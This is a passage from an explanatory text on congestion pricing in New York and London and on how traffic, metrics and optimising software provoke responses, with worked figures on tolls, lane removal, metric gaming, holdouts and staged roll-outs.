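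Speeds rose sharply for a modest fall in traffic because many of the roads were on the steep part of their congestion curve. On the standard curve used earlier, removing a tenth of the cars raises speed by 5 per cent on the quieter road and by 17 per cent on the busier one. In the first version of the paper, the Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost a similar share of their traffic, but speeds rose by 5 miles an hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel. At three in the afternoon, average speeds doubled in the Lincoln Tunnel but did not change on the Manhattan Bridge.

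### Who gained in New York

Many economists were unsure whether the toll would push traffic onto roads just outside the zone. Cook and colleagues found that traffic outside it also sped up, with little sign of slowdowns elsewhere. Someone who stops driving into Manhattan also stops using the roads that lead there. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on stretches where at least 80 per cent of drivers had been going into the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 per cent on highways and main roads where fewer than 20 per cent had been. The first version of the paper found that speeds in the Bronx had fallen by 2.5 per cent, but data up to June 2025 showed a rise there too.

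The draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* estimate what private-car drivers gained each day, valuing their time at $40 an hour.

| Trips | Number a day | Hours saved | Saved per trip | Net effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the zone, with the toll | 274,000 | 12,780 | 2.8 minutes | −$1.7 million |
| All others, without the toll | 27.3 million | 89,930 | 12 seconds | +$3.6 million |

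The average driver who paid the toll would have to value her time at $169 an hour to break even. Most of the benefit went to people who paid no toll and probably never noticed the time they saved. Their benefit is also the less certain part of the estimate. If they saved an average of 6 seconds per trip instead of 12, drivers as a whole would gain almost nothing. The figures exclude both the tolls, about $2.2 million a day that the city can spend on public transport, and any loss to people who gave up driving into the zone.

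Ambulance travel times are a useful check because the toll was not designed to reduce them. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency calls on either side of 60th Street before and after the toll. It found that travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent, with little sign that the delay had moved to neighbouring areas.

A year-on-year comparison can understate the toll's effect if traffic was already slowing. Taxi trips that started or ended in the zone were only 1.4 per cent faster in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*, but taxi speeds had been falling since 2021. If they would have fallen by another 5 per cent without the toll, the toll raised them by nearly 7 per cent.

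By autumn 2026, however, the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds had dropped to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its public records, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026). Returning commuters don't seem to be the reason, since weekday entries from March to mid-September were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 per cent, while those by taxis and other hired cars rose by 2 per cent and made up more than a third of the total.

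Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that New York's congestion toll does little about congestion inside the zone, because private cars are a minority of the traffic there and hired cars pay little. People can also respond to a toll by changing when they travel. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, found that 5.75 per cent of activity shifted in time around the 5 am start of the weekday charge, but no such shift at the other times the price changes.

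### Why London's gain faded

London introduced its congestion charge in February 2003, at £5 a day. In the first full year, congestion in the zone fell by 30 per cent and traffic by 15 per cent, according to Transport for London (TfL), which runs the scheme. TfL measures congestion as the extra minutes that other traffic adds to each kilometre of travel. Its *Fifth Annual Impacts Monitoring Report* (2007) put congestion in 2006 at only 8 per cent below the level before the charge. By 2008 the whole improvement had gone, according to TfL's *Congestion charging five years on*.

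Induced traffic doesn't seem to explain this, because the number of vehicles entering the zone was still 21 per cent lower than before the charge. TfL blamed a loss of road space. Utility companies were digging up streets to replace water and gas mains, and the city had given buses, pedestrians and cyclists more room and more time at junctions.

TfL also claimed that the charge was still keeping congestion roughly 30 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If congestion before the charge was 100, it was 92 in 2006, so the claim implies about 131 without the charge. That is possible, but TfL had no comparison city to test it against and had an interest in showing that the charge worked.

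*London Stalling*, a London Assembly report, offers another explanation for the city's later congestion. Private car use had fallen, but there were more delivery vans and private hire cars, and less road space. These changes cannot easily explain the congestion in 2006, when TfL found that traffic circulating inside the zone was about the same as in earlier years of the charge. They are a more convincing explanation for the following decade. Once van drivers have paid a flat daily charge, it does nothing to discourage them from driving around all day, which is one reason the London Assembly's *Congestion Charge needs urgent reform* (2017) called for charges that depend on where and when people drive.

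London also gave up some traffic speed by choice. The congestion charge freed road space, and the city used part of it for better crossings and bus services. Cars ended up no faster, but bus passengers and pedestrians were better off. The roadworks that also slowed traffic are harder to count as a benefit of the charge.

### Taking road space away

A city that wants less traffic can use the loop in reverse by removing a lane. The table applies the earlier congestion curve to a road that loses 10 per cent of its capacity.

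| Traffic / capacity before | Drivers' elasticity | Trip before | Trip if nobody responds | Trip after the response | Traffic that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 23.0 minutes | 24.6 | 24.1 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 23.0 minutes | 24.6 | 23.9 | 3.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 35.2 minutes | 43.1 | 38.9 | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 35.2 minutes | 43.1 | 37.7 | 6.5% |

On the busier road with an elasticity of 1, the response cancels about two-thirds of the expected delay. A planner who ignored it would forecast an extra eight minutes instead of the true two and a half. As with a widening, though, the response cannot cancel the whole change.

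Hackney Citizen's *LTNs and bus lanes increase congestion in parts of London* (2026) reports TfL officials' admission that some new bus lanes and low traffic neighbourhoods, which keep through traffic off residential streets, made congestion worse for cars on certain roads. Total traffic in an area can fall while the main road beside it gets slower, especially if many drivers only change their route.

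The amount of traffic that disappears also varies. After the bridge fire in Rouen, fewer cars crossed the river in total. In central London, the number of vehicles entering the zone stayed about the same while road space shrank and congestion rose. The charge may explain this, because it had already put off the drivers who cared least about their trips. Those still willing to pay £8 a day were probably less likely to give up over a few more minutes of delay.

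Removing road space works better when people have another way to travel. If the lane goes to buses, it can set off a reinforcing loop in which better service attracts more passengers and more passengers support better service. Without a good alternative, some people just stop making the trip.

### Choosing a different objective

A navigation app that aimed for the system optimum could reduce congestion without charging anyone. In the ring-road example, it could send each driver along the direct road every other day, so that everybody's trip averaged 45 minutes instead of 60.

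On days when the app sends a driver around the ring road, she could save almost half an hour by ignoring it. The Google Maps experiment avoided this problem by diverting fewer than 2 per cent of trips, and only onto routes that took about as long. A larger gain would require drivers to give up more time, and probably a toll to enforce this.

A system-wide objective also depends on what the designer includes in the system. If New York had counted only the drivers who paid the toll, it would have recorded a loss of $1.7 million a day and missed 88 per cent of the hours saved. Counting vehicles when the goal is to move people causes similar mistakes. Suppose a lane carries 800 cars an hour with 1.2 people in each, or 960 people. Forty buses an hour with 40 passengers each would carry 1,600, but average vehicle delay would give a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it.

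Speed is also a weak metric because destinations can move. Suppose new roads raise a suburb's average speed from 30 to 40 kilometres an hour. Over ten years, employers spread out along the roads, and the average commute grows from 10 kilometres to 15. Despite the higher speed, the commute now takes 22.5 minutes instead of 20.

A planner who counted the jobs, shops and clinics within half an hour of residents would notice if these were moving out of reach. She would also see the benefit of opening a clinic nearby, even though it doesn't make any road faster. But such a count needs good data on land use, and it includes jobs that residents aren't qualified to do. The cutoff could also tempt her to favour destinations just over half an hour away. If a business park with 20,000 jobs is 31 minutes away, cutting two minutes from the drive adds all 20,000 to the score, while cutting ten minutes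 from a 45-minute drive to another park adds nothing. Giving nearer destinations more weight instead of using a cutoff would remove that jump.

### Adding metrics, and how people game them

A second metric can reveal a loss that the first does not show. London's congestion charge is meant to reduce both traffic and congestion, according to the Greater London Authority. Because Transport for London measured the two separately, it could tell that congestion had returned but traffic had not. A city that tracked only speed might have blamed returning drivers and raised the charge, when better control of roadworks would have helped more.

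But once a new metric affects someone's pay or job, that person has a reason to manipulate it too. Suppose a hospital manager has ten hours a week to spend on her targets, and each hour of real work improves the waiting-time score for new patients by one point. After a scandal over delayed follow-up visits, her employer adds a follow-up score with equal weight. An hour spent relabelling overdue visits as "optional" improves that score by three points. She can now raise her total most by spending all ten hours relabelling, so she stops doing the real work for new patients that the old target encouraged.

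Setting a minimum for the second score would be better than adding the two together, because she could not offset a failure on one by doing well on the other. She could still relabel just enough visits to reach the minimum. It would help more if someone with no stake in the result phoned a random sample of patients.

Extra metrics also make it easier to find one that supports a preferred conclusion. If a policy has no effect and a city checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to change, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. New York's measures are not random in this way, but opponents of the toll can still quote taxi speeds, and supporters can quote the estimate from Google Maps. Choosing the main measure before the policy starts makes such selective quoting harder.

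### Optimising for the response

Designers can also build software that takes people's responses into account when selecting an action. Support for the methods below comes mostly from theory and simulations, so it is weaker than the evidence for road tolls.

The bus company's software, which kept shrinking the fleet, assumed that each bus would still take £480 a day after the cut from 64 buses to 48, but takings fell to £360 per bus. From these two figures, the company can estimate that each bus removed lowers the daily takings of every remaining bus by £7.50. Software that included this effect in its forecast would go back to 64 buses. However, the company would have lost £4,480 a day in profit while running the smaller fleet, and two data points are a risky basis for predicting what would happen with 20 buses.

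Looking for a performatively optimal model instead of a stable one requires the engineer to experiment or make assumptions about how people will respond.

Optimising accuracy can also cause harm. In the earlier loan example, 40 per cent of group B would repay if there were no difference in interest, but the most accurate model charged them so much that only 25 per cent did. The bank could discourage this by adding a penalty to the error, equal to a weight times the square of the change in repayment rates.

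| Weight on the penalty | Best value of t | Group B's repayment rate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25% | 0.210 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 30.4% | 0.215 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 35.4% | 0.229 |

A weight of 1 removes more than a third of the harm to group B and makes the predictions only slightly worse. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting users' tastes had a similar effect in simulation.

A penalty like this discourages good changes as well as bad ones. A school's model that prompts staff to help struggling pupils is meant to change who graduates, and penalising that change would defeat its purpose. The designer therefore has to decide which changes are unwelcome and estimate what people would have done without the system.

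### Keeping some people out

A *randomised holdout* is a randomly chosen group that does not get the optimiser. Suppose 60 per cent of users' clicks are on politics when a new recommender starts. A year later, the figure is 90 per cent among users who got the recommender and 65 per cent in a holdout that saw randomly chosen stories. That year's news probably accounts for about 5 points of the 30-point rise, and the recommender for the other 25.

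The holdout must last as long as the response takes to develop, and its members get worse service throughout. For films this may not matter much. In the earlier medical example, where treatment cut the complication rate from 40 to 10 per cent, withholding it from 100 patients would cause about 30 extra complications. Recording who received the treatment and adjusting for it would be less reliable, but much easier to defend.

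Holdouts are also subject to interference, because a viewer who gets random recommendations still chooses from videos that people made to rank well in the recommender. As with trials on roads, a company may need to hold out whole cities or countries.

### Growing in stages

Releasing an optimiser in stages limits the damage if the response is worse than expected. On Braess's network with the hidden shortcut, the average trip took 65 minutes before anyone had the app. If the company releases the app in stages, the average is 64.7 minutes with 500 users, 65 with 1,000 and 67.5 with 2,000. A rule to go back a stage if the average rises above 65 would return the roll-out from 2,000 users to 1,000.

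The rule has to account for everyone on the road. With 2,000 users, people who have the app get to work in 60 minutes, five minutes less than before, while everyone else takes 75. A company that looked only at its customers' travel times would keep expanding. The company also needs a way to refuse new users, because any driver would still save time by installing the app.

The company should write down the rule before it starts. By the third stage, it has customers to please and a reason to explain away bad results. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. When there is no real effect, engineers who check the data five times, using the usual 5 per cent significance test each time, will still find one about 14 per cent of the time. A rule fixed in advance can set a stricter test for each check.

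Stages must also last long enough to show whether early gains hold. If New York had judged its toll after four months, it would have credited the toll with a 15 per cent gain in speed, which later fell to 10 per cent. London's first-year figures also looked far better than those of 2006. New York is raising its charge in stages, to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, but the dates do not depend on the results. The draft slides suggest that traffic could still speed up on only some roads. Even at three in the morning, traffic in the zone averages less than 15 miles an hour.

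### When to accept the offset

Any remedy that suppresses a response also stops people from doing something they wanted to do. Suppose a family can afford to heat only one room, at £600 a year. After insulation, the same warmth would cost £300, but they heat the whole house for £540. The extra heating uses up £240 of the £300 saving, so the offset share is 80 per cent. A limit on their heating would recover that £240 but leave the other rooms cold. If the purpose of the insulation was to protect their health, the extra heating is a large part of the benefit.

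Accepting the offset is better when the extra use benefits new users more than it harms others. This is easily true of new passengers on a half-empty train, but usually not of new drivers on a crowded road.

Even on a crowded road, keeping new drivers off is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost of doing it. In the earlier example of a widened road, keeping off all 200 new drivers would gain 57 hours a morning, so a toll system with running costs equivalent to 60 hours would leave the public worse off than the extra traffic did. Running costs can be high. TfL estimated that when London's charge was £5, its benefits were 1.5 times its operating cost, so operating it used up about two-thirds of the benefit.

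Where a toll is cheap to collect and matches the harm each trip causes, planners do not have to decide which new trips deserve road space. A plumber with an urgent job will pay the toll, and someone who could just as easily travel at noon will wait. Traffic may still grow after a road is improved, but the new trips will be worth more to the people making them than the delay they cause.
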